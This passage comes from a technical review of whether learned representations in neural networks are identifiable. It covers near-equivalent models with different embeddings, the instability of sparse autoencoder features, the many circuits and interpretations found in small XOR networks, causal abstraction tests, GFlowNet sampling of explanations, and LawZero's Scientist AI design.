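Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when someone appends "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and a linear probe can predict its answers from the embedding of the text alone. If the directions the probe uses lie in the parts of the embedding that contribute to the model's predictions, such a probe exists for every equivalent model. A probe that relies on other directions may work for one model and fail for its equivalents, so a researcher should check that the direction affects some prediction before drawing general conclusions from the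 probe.

Marconato and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same text would be equivalent if both could match its distribution exactly. Real models can't, because they have a fixed number of dimensions and a model of this form gives every string some probability, even the many strings that never occur in human writing. Two real models therefore make similar predictions at best, but the theorems above require identical ones.

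### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. It averages log(p/q), the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities p. Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that an image shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.000007. But the log-odds of a dog against a spaceship are 6.9 in the first classifier and −6.9 in the second, and log-odds determine the embedding.

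Nielsen and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises this weakness. In their construction, the embeddings of each class form a cluster near that class's unembedding, and the second model has the same clusters in a different order. Both models give the correct class the highest probability for every input, but the clusters have different neighbours. Lengthening the unembeddings raises the probability that both models give the correct class, so their differences on the unlikely classes contribute less and less to the KL divergence, while the embeddings do not change.

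In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly related and 0 if they are uncorrelated, stayed at about 0.001. Two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with entirely different representations. Language models routinely meet the conditions for this problem because most tokens are implausible in most contexts.

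It is less clear whether trained networks make nearly equal predictions from dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. This is good evidence against inferring similar representations from similar performance. It is not an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal.

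They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Even the CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional representations were too far apart for the guarantee to be informative. On a simple artificial task, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

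### From log-odds to concepts

Token log-odds are facts about text, and an interpreter usually wants facts about topics, sentiments or intentions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect the two. They assume that discrete concepts c generate both the text so far and the next token, and that the next token depends on the text only through those concepts:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x).

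Under their conditions the embedding is approximately

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log posterior probability of every combination of concept values. Two texts that differ only in one binary concept then differ along a fixed direction. This would explain why the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" resembles the one between "man" and "woman".

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Besides diverse tokens, it requires that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that switching between the tokens used in the proof hardly changes the concepts' probabilities. This last requirement is awkward because Liu and colleagues construct A from the differences in concept probabilities between tokens. Shrinking those differences reduces the error, but it may reduce the concepts' contribution just as fast.

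A is generally not invertible. Twenty-seven binary concepts have about 134 million combinations of values, while an embedding has a few thousand numbers, so many different sets of beliefs about the concepts must map to the same embedding. A is therefore a much weaker connection than a linear map between two representations of equal size.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on several families of language models, using 27 counterfactual pairs that each differ in one binary concept. They computed the difference in representation for each pair and trained a linear classifier for each concept. Each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the others, as the theory predicts. This result is consistent with the theory but not a severe test of it, because the weights and the differences came from the same pairs, and unrelated directions in thousands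 of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

### Classifiers that recover the variables behind their labels

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study the analogous question for supervised classifiers. They assume that the true latent variables z determine the label probabilities through linear scores W*z. Let n′ be the rank of W*, the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels. A classifier whose last layer has at least n′ units can match these probabilities exactly. When it does, its representation h(z) and readout matrix U satisfy Uh(z) = W*z, up to a shift common to all labels. The part of the representation that affects the scores is therefore linear in z. With fewer than n′ units, the best representation is generally nonlinear in z.

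They checked this threshold with n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 units. A nonlinear encoder fitted the probabilities better than a linear one below 8 units, and both fitted them almost perfectly with 8 or more.

Zhou and Klindt need stronger assumptions to recover the variables individually. There must be as many units as latent variables, and the activations and latent variables must all be nonnegative. Within each class, the latent variables must be independent and exponentially distributed. They also assume that the classes are equally common and have equal entropy, and that training keeps activations small while holding their variance fixed.

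Such training would separate the variables because giving each its own unit minimizes the mean square activation when activations can't be negative. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that tracks z₁ alone has a mean square activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A unit that tracks (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its mean square is 3. Subtracting the variables would avoid this increase, but the activation would sometimes be negative, which isn't permitted.

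In simulations with ten random seeds, every set-up recovered the latent variables up to a linear map, but each unit represented a single variable only when the latent variables were sparse and non-negative and the activations were also non-negative. Allowing negative latent variables did a lot of harm, while moderate violations of most other assumptions had little effect.

Zhou and Klindt also consider layers with fewer units than latent variables. If only a few variables are active at a time, and no two such combinations produce the same activity in the layer, one can recover all the variables by finding the sparsest combination that explains the activity. Sparse autoencoders are based on this idea. But the linear map from variables to activity is unknown in practice. An unsupervised method that had to learn it reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time,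 and a lower correlation when more were active.

All these results assume that the labels' log-odds are linear in the true variables. If the log-odds are linear in temperature, for example, they are not linear in its logarithm, so the assumption itself rules out the logarithm. Zhou and Klindt concede that the largest gap between their theory and real data is that a true sparse process may not exist.

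### Predictors that learn without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled data by predicting one part from another, and many predict the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) argues that mutual information gives no reason to prefer one representation to another, because invertible changes of variables leave it unchanged. This is an objection to the popular explanation that these networks succeed by maximizing the mutual information between related inputs. In the paper's image experiments, adding mutual information to the training objective made no systematic difference to accuracy.

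They propose instead that successful methods match the distribution of the learned representations to an assumed model while keeping the representations spread out. Their main theorem assumes that each new latent state is a predictable value plus Gaussian noise with constant covariance. It also requires that the encoder never give two observations the same representation and that the predictions cover the latent space. The best representation then equals the true latent state up to a linear map and a shift.

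The theorem relies on the noise being the same size at every value of the latent variable. Suppose the noise typically moves a latent variable z by 0.1, whatever its value, and a network learns the cube of z. The same noise then moves the learned variable by about 0.3 near z = 1 and about 1.2 near z = 2. No model with constant noise can fit both, so the network can't use the cube. The theorem thus selects the coordinates in which the noise is uniform, and a variable with more noise at high values than at low ones would violate its assumptions.

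Mikulasch and Zenke tested this with images of a moving dot whose position followed nonlinear dynamics. A linear readout from the learned representation explained 94% of the variance in the dot's true position. Popular methods with a cruder way of keeping representations spread out recovered this system only approximately, and recovery became harder with more latent variables.

*DSReg* separates a linear mixture of latent variables into individual variables, without using labels or reconstructing the observations. It starts from LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues had proved that LeJEPA recovers independent Gaussian latent variables up to a rotation if they all have the same correlation between successive moments. With equal correlations, time order can't determine the rotation, so finding it requires other information.

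The method uses each latent variable's footprint, the set of observed variables that it affects. Suppose one latent variable affects only the first of two sensors and another affects both, which makes three connections. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees produces two blends that each affect both sensors, which makes four. By the theorem, if all footprints differ and no influences cancel by coincidence, the rotation with the fewest connections recovers every latent variable up to order and sign. Unlike the earlier sparsity conditions, the theorem allows one footprint to contain another. The method estimates the connections by fitting local linear regressions of the observations on the representation.

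For encoders trained on simulated images, the method recovered the latent variables as well as a rotation fitted using their true values. With eight latent variables, the two recovery scores stayed within 0.001 of each other as the representation grew to 32 dimensions. When two variables had identical footprints, the method recovered only the plane they span, as the theory predicts.

In raw images, different variables may often affect the same pixels. For example, the horizontal and vertical positions of a ball that can roll anywhere do. Adding up the pixel values in each column would help, since those sums depend only on the horizontal position, but choosing that summary requires some prior knowledge of the variables. The paper does allow preprocessing chosen in advance. All its tests use simulated or rendered data.

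### Agreement between separately trained models

Separately trained networks often develop similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. If so, agreement between models would be evidence that their variables are the right ones.

There is good evidence that separately trained networks converge to some extent. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of self-supervised networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the networks' representations came closer to being linearly related with more training, data and hidden units. Zhou and Klindt measured how closely individual units matched their best counterparts in another network. In all twelve ordered comparisons among four vision networks, units that an automatic score rated as easier to interpret had closer counterparts. The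 pattern was weaker in three language models. For neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

But the linear theorem predicts much of this agreement without assuming that the representations are true. Two models that match the same distribution must have linearly related representations, whatever produced that distribution. The four sizes of GPT-2 share their training text and most of their design, so their similarity is to be expected. Roeder and colleagues warn that models trained on a biased data set may therefore learn the same biased representation. For example, if ten networks learned to detect COVID-19 from the same radiographs, all ten might rely on the laterality markers.

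Architecture can also produce agreement. In Nielsen and colleagues' artificial task, all networks learned from the same distribution, but the wide ones agreed with each other more than the narrow ones did. Wide networks are therefore biased towards particular solutions, and this bias could lead to the same wrong solution every time.

Nielsen and colleagues, however, cite studies in which representations stayed similar despite changes in data set, architecture and training objective. Identical training data can't explain this similarity, though different data sets may still share sources and selection effects.

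Agreement between two networks is stronger evidence that their shared variable is real when they would be unlikely to agree on an artefact. Suppose they would agree with a probability of 0.9 on a real sign of disease. If they learned from the same hospital's images, they might also agree with a probability of 0.9 on an artefact, so their agreement would not be evidence either way. If they learned from hospitals with different equipment and labelling habits, the second probability might be 0.1, and agreement would multiply the odds in favour of a real sign by nine. The macaque comparison is the right kind of test for this reason, although its results are still too weak to be conclusive.

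Disagreement between networks is easier to interpret than agreement. If no linear map relates the representations of equally accurate networks trained on the same data, then accuracy on those data did not determine the representation. A researcher who studied only one of the networks could not detect this.

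## Features, circuits and algorithms read out of a trained network

If two language models make the same predictions, their last layers differ by at most a linear map. No comparable theorem covers the earlier layers, where researchers look for most of their explanations. To get variables that a person could name, they have to add an assumption, usually that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions but uses only a few at a time.

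### What sparsity can identify

A sparse autoencoder puts this assumption into practice. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, f(x), and its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W f(x) + b. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)),

where S penalizes activity, usually by adding up the sizes of the feature activations, and λ sets how much this matters compared with accurate reconstruction. A popular variant called TopK has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

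Whether this fixes the directions depends on how sparse the data are. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the true features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on three lines through the origin, and a plot shows their directions. If two features can be active at once, the data fill the plane. The point (1, 1) is then both the sum of the first two features and 1.41 times the third, and any two directions that aren't parallel can describe every point.

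Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, rule out such cases with the spark condition, which requires that two different lists with at most k active features never produce the same activation vector. They adapt a theorem from older work on dictionary learning to show that, for d features, some set of k × C(d, k)² samples is enough to identify the dictionary, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the condition and reproduce these samples exactly, with at most k active features per sample, are the same up to the order and scale of their features.

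The theorem shows that sparsity can be enough, but it requires a lot of data. The formula gives 940,800 samples for 16 features with three active, and about 10²²⁰ for 32,768 features with 32 active. Fewer samples may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Sparsity can also favour a false dictionary over the true one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a failure called absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific feature already includes part of its direction. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. If the activation for "short" is the sum of the two, the sparsity penalty under the true dictionary is 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing the second direction with the diagonal between them leaves only one active feature and reduces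 the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

Barez and colleagues add that the classical theorems require nearly perpendicular directions, which is probably unrealistic for language models. One remedy is to train the language model together with the autoencoder and push the directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the modified model and may differ from those of the original.

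### Whether two runs find the same features

The simplest test of uniqueness is to train the autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

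Two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, had 42% of their features in common. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, the overlap was 30%. Training more autoencoders slowly increased the number of features with a counterpart, but with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

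Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might never have found the first feature.

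Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They generated artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each autoencoder by the average cosine similarity between its learned directions and the true ones, under the best pairing. The TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 and the standard one 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder had learned very little. On activations from real language models, the directions learned in two TopK runs had an average similarity of about 0.80, which is far above chance in so many dimensions.

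The average similarity can be 0.80 even if a large minority of features are unshared. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. The two papers do disagree about architecture, because Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the standard type. The artificial test may have favored TopK by giving it the true number of features and the true k, neither of which is known for a language model.

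As with separately trained networks, agreement between runs would not rule out a shared error, because every run might absorb the "starts with S" feature in the same way.

Instability seems concentrated in features that matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in a new run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. An autoencoder can therefore perform well even if many of its features are not reproducible, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

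Gerasimov and colleagues also showed how such features can arise in an artificial model. When a true feature occupied several dimensions instead of one, different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it along different axes. This is a small-scale version of the psychologists' rotation problem. In such cases, a researcher can still make a claim about the subspace, but not about any single feature in it.

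### Explainable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually check what a feature means by having a language model describe the text that activates it. They then measure how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. They found features that looked interpretable even in these networks, and these prediction scores did not distinguish them from trained networks.

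A random network has learned nothing, but its input is still ordinary text, and each token still has its own vector. A direction that responds to percentage signs can therefore exist before training starts. The label "percentage signs" would be correct for that feature, but it would not describe anything the network had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe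 on the activations predicted this better than chance.

Some of the correlations could be due to chance, since an analyst who tests 200 irrelevant components at the 5% level should expect about ten to appear significant. Chance is a poor explanation for the probe's success, because the probe worked on sentences outside its training set. A more likely explanation is that the average of a sentence's random word vectors still depends on whether the sentence contains "wonderful" or "awful". Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this kind of false discovery, but comparing the trained network with a random one would reveal it.

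### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A description score is observational evidence, on the lowest rung of the causal ladder, whereas steering (changing a feature and watching the output) is an intervention. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence on 382,459 sentences generated from a grammar, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how strongly pairs of these concepts were correlated. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

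Most of the features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from them almost perfectly. But each concept was spread across many features, and a classifier generally kept improving until it used about ten. The autoencoders had therefore recovered the concepts up to a linear map, but not as individual features. Probes trained on the correct labels did better than all the autoencoders unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated, so labels are probably the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

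The same features were much worse at controlling individual concepts. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with it, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. They defined selectivity as the change in the target divided by the total change in the values of the other concepts. With weakly correlated concepts in Pythia, average selectivity was 0.84 for TopK and 0.29 for the standard type. A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects total more than three times the intended effect, although they are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science".

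The features hardly interfere with each other. When the researchers steered two at once, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly. But each feature has side effects of its own. The choice of feature may partly explain them, because Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that best detect a concept are almost entirely different from those that best control it. Sentences from a grammar are also much simpler than real text. Even so, the result is good evidence that a feature can detect a concept cleanly without controlling it cleanly.

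### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Features are only the parts of an explanation. Researchers also hope to find a circuit that combines them to produce a behaviour, and an algorithm that the circuit carries out. Large networks have too many possible circuits to check, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

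The researchers' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible subnetwork by deleting everything outside it, and 85 subnetworks computed XOR without error.

Next, to find out what each circuit does, they went through it layer by layer and listed every logic gate that matched each neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into that neuron. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in all. These counts exclude relabellings that only swap 0 and 1, and interpretations in which several neurons jointly represent one gate.

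A neuron in another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, but "neither" if the cutoff is 0.321. Both descriptions are correct, and each leads to a different account of the later layers.

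Some of the rival interpretations differ only slightly. In the same network, two of them agree on every gate except the last. In one, the last gate outputs the negation of its first input, and in the other it outputs "the second input but not the first". These gates give different answers only when both of their inputs are 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. An experimenter could force the combination and see which gate is right. The 85 circuits may also overlap heavily, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The large totals therefore overstate the number of serious rivals, but they still show that perfect accuracy and a consistent set of gates are not enough to choose an explanation.

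### Starting from the algorithm

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, writing down a candidate algorithm and then looking for its variables in the network. The standard test is the interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input and record the activations of the neurons that are thought to represent some variable. Then they run it on a base input while forcing those neurons to take the recorded values. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

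One algorithm for XOR computes P = "at least one input is 1" and Q = "not both are 1", and then answers "P and Q". With (0, 0) as the base, P is 0 and Q is 1. Importing P = 1 from the source (0, 1) changes the algorithm's answer from 0 to 1, so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Four inputs give 16 pairs, so one mismatch lowers the accuracy to 94%.

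Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their main network. For each, they searched all groups of neurons, and all ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0 and 1, for mappings between the algorithm's variables and the neurons. They counted only mappings that scored 100% for every variable and were not part of a larger mapping, which kept near-copies out of the total. They found 159, with some for each algorithm, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

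In the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 ways of writing XOR with "and", "or" and "not" up to a fixed depth, and only four had a valid mapping. This result depended on requiring the mapping to assign different variables to separate groups of neurons.

Without such limits, the test is almost worthless. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any algorithm fits if the mapping is unrestricted, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits them with a proof that existing methods can, in general, find explanations even in random networks. To see how this can happen, suppose one layer gives the four XOR inputs four different activation vectors, and the rest of the network turns each vector into the right answer. The mapping must read P and Q off each vector and supply a vector for each combination of P and Q that an interchange requires.

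1. The four inputs produce the combinations (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). For each of these, the mapping can supply a vector that the network really uses, and the output will be right.
2. Interchanges can call for one other combination, (0, 0), for which the algorithm answers 0. The mapping can supply any unused vector that makes the network output 0.
3. Every interchange now succeeds.

The same trick works for a different algorithm, with P′ = "only the first input is 1", Q′ = "only the second is 1" and the answer "P′ or Q′". Here the missing combination is (1, 1), and the mapping needs an unused vector that makes the network output 1. Both algorithms now score 100% because the mapping can be arbitrary, but the experimenter has learned only that the network computes XOR and that the layer distinguishes the inputs. Arbitrary mixing functions caused the same problem in nonlinear ICA. As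 there, the analyst has to restrict the mapping and give a reason to think that the restriction suits this network.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five and trained networks on different gates. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are underestimates because the researchers excluded circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

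Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more neurons, and these experiments cannot show which of the two opposing effects is larger in a language model.

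The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by much narrower ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of the network, which has layers of three, three, three and one neurons. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is a clever way to avoid an impossible search of the whole network, but it is weak evidence about larger networks. The part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, and they had designed the network so that everything passes through three neurons.

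### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

A large number of circuits would matter less if they were all versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of circuits they found in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a sequence they had already seen, so that after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, they should predict D. The researchers created five conditions by drawing the words from each of four bands, ranging from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They then searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes every connection the model can lose with little effect on its output. Three searches per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

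Most of the variation among the circuits came from the search itself rather than from specialization by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had on average 38% of their combined connections in common, and two from different bands had 37%. Across all five models, the difference was statistically reliable but only one to three percentage points.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra connections do by adding connections found in only one condition to those found in all five. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. If rare words had their own mechanism, the connections found only for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

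Interchange interventions gave the same result. The researchers moved the activations at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

A failure to find differences is convincing only if the tests would have detected any that existed. To check this, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorized. In six networks, separate experiments had confirmed that the two rules used different components. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. The method can therefore detect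 two mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how finely it is tested. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. When Makou and colleagues did this for the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the connections the search had selected.

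This is a good reason not to infer two mechanisms from two different circuits, but it resolves less of the uniqueness problem than the title suggests. Makou and colleagues concede that the model may contain several independent routes to the same answer, in which case more than one circuit would be real. Their tests treat each connection as a whole, so they could miss differences between word positions or between features inside a component. The tests also don't establish what the shared mechanism computes. The 85 XOR circuits had an average of more than 500 interpretations each, so agreement on a circuit might not settle its interpretation.

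They sensibly advise researchers to run the search several times, keep the connections that most runs select, and test each circuit on the other conditions before calling it specialized. Researchers can then claim to have found an equivalence class of circuits with a stable core.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes handling this ambiguity with statistical inference, treating an explanation as an estimate of an unknown quantity and the records of the network's computation as the data. The analyst first states which explanations are possible and what question they should answer, then checks whether the data could distinguish between them. The analyst should also report how uncertain the estimate is and test the estimate against a specific alternative.

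The simplest alternative is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Suppose a probe detects sentiment in a trained network with 80% accuracy and does as well in only 3 of 100 random networks. The usual calculation, (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), gives a p-value of 0.04. If the probe does as well in 60 of them, the 80% accuracy is no evidence that training produced a representation of sentiment. When Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues applied such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and many effects became much smaller.

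They rightly call this a very low bar, because almost any trained network differs from a random one in some way. Beating the random network therefore does little to support a specific explanation. A better comparison network would share everything with the trained one except the mechanism in question. To test a claim that a network tracks grammar, for example, one could train the same architecture on sentences with scrambled word order.

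Repeated runs can show how much an estimate varies, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. For the second XOR network, the estimate of the algorithm would have to be a set of four formulas until someone finds an experiment that separates them.

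## Hypotheses stated in words as latent variables

The XOR network had so many interpretations partly because analysts had to label its neurons themselves. Some researchers avoid that step by building predictors whose latent variables are sentences. Each variable then already has a label, but readers still have to check whether the predictor uses the sentence in its ordinary sense.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to their probability

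Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated a passage of reasoning as a latent variable. Let X be a question or opening text, Y the answer, and Z a passage that leads from one to the other. A language model's probability for the answer is then

p(Y|X) = Σ_Z p(Z|X) p(Y|XZ).

This is the same kind of sum as in the commuter's model, except that Z can be any string of text. In one of their examples, X is the film review "A deeply moving storyline", Y is the label "subjective", and Z is "This review expresses personal feelings".

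By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a passage Z is proportional to p(XZY). This is easy to compute for any one passage by multiplying the probabilities that the language model assigns to the tokens of XZY. Drawing passages from the posterior is much harder, because a language model writes from left to right. It would have to choose the first word of Z based on the answer that comes after it, allowing for every way the passage might continue.

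Hu and colleagues therefore train a language model to do the sampling. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a network to produce each object with a probability proportional to a reward, and set the reward to p(XZY). Suppose a train is late, and the joint probabilities of three explanations are 0.18 for a signal fault, 0.06 for a missing driver and 0.02 for ice on the line. These sum to 0.26, so the sampler should produce the explanations 69%, 23% and 8% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximizes the reward, so it could produce the signal fault every time.

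The training never needs the total of 0.26, which would be impossible to compute for real text. It compares two points at which the same passage could stop. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for stopping at each point, and q₁ and q₂ are the sampler's probabilities of producing the two versions, the loss is

(log[R₁q₂ / (R₂q₁)])².

This is zero when q₁/q₂ = R₁/R₂. If "a signal failed" has three times the reward of "a signal failed in the rain", the sampler has to generate the shorter version three times as often.

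Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a simple task, getting a language model with 6 billion parameters to produce random whole numbers up to 100. The KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Reward-maximizing training taught the model to produce valid numbers, but it still produced some much more often than others because every valid number received the same reward. Sampling varied explanations also helped with classification. With ten labelled examples, the method was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at recognizing subjective sentences.

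The posterior here is a distribution over texts, so if journalists blame signal faults more often than signals fail, a sampler trained this way will do the same. The meanings of the explanations are also less secure when researchers then train the language model itself on the sampled passages, as Hu and colleagues did in one experiment. The model could swap the roles of "personal feelings" and "plain facts", both when it writes explanations and when it draws conclusions from them, without changing the probability of any answer. Such a swap is unlikely if the model already uses these words in their usual sense before training, but the fit to the answers doesn't rule it out.

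### From texts to truth values

LawZero, a nonprofit that grew out of Yoshua Bengio's research, is developing the Scientist AI design, in which the latent variables are truth values instead of texts. Each valid sentence names a variable that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For example, "Yoshua said hello" names a variable, but "Hello!" does not because it is neither true nor false.

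The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts as a generator, which proposes hypotheses, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version and calls them the Explainer and the Predictor.

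The design depends on a step called contextualization, which rewrites the training data. A record counts as a factual observation if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. If a web page states that the Earth is flat, the record contains only the fact that the page stated this. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of such pages. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized records would mainly learn about the people who make it.

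Suppose the data contain the record "A wrote x". The Explainer has to include x itself among the latent variables, and it can add others, such as the author's motives. In the simplest case the Predictor's probability for the record is

p(A wrote x) = p(x true) p(A wrote x | x true) + p(x false) p(A wrote x | x false).

No record shows whether the statement x is true, but training can still adjust p(x true) because it affects the prediction of something the data do contain. A user can then ask for the probability that x is true rather than the probability that someone would write it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can evaluate several sets of sentences from the Explainer and average the results.

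Much of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for contextualization but don't give an algorithm for it. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had so far used these sampling methods only for short theories in narrow domains.

### What repeated use can anchor

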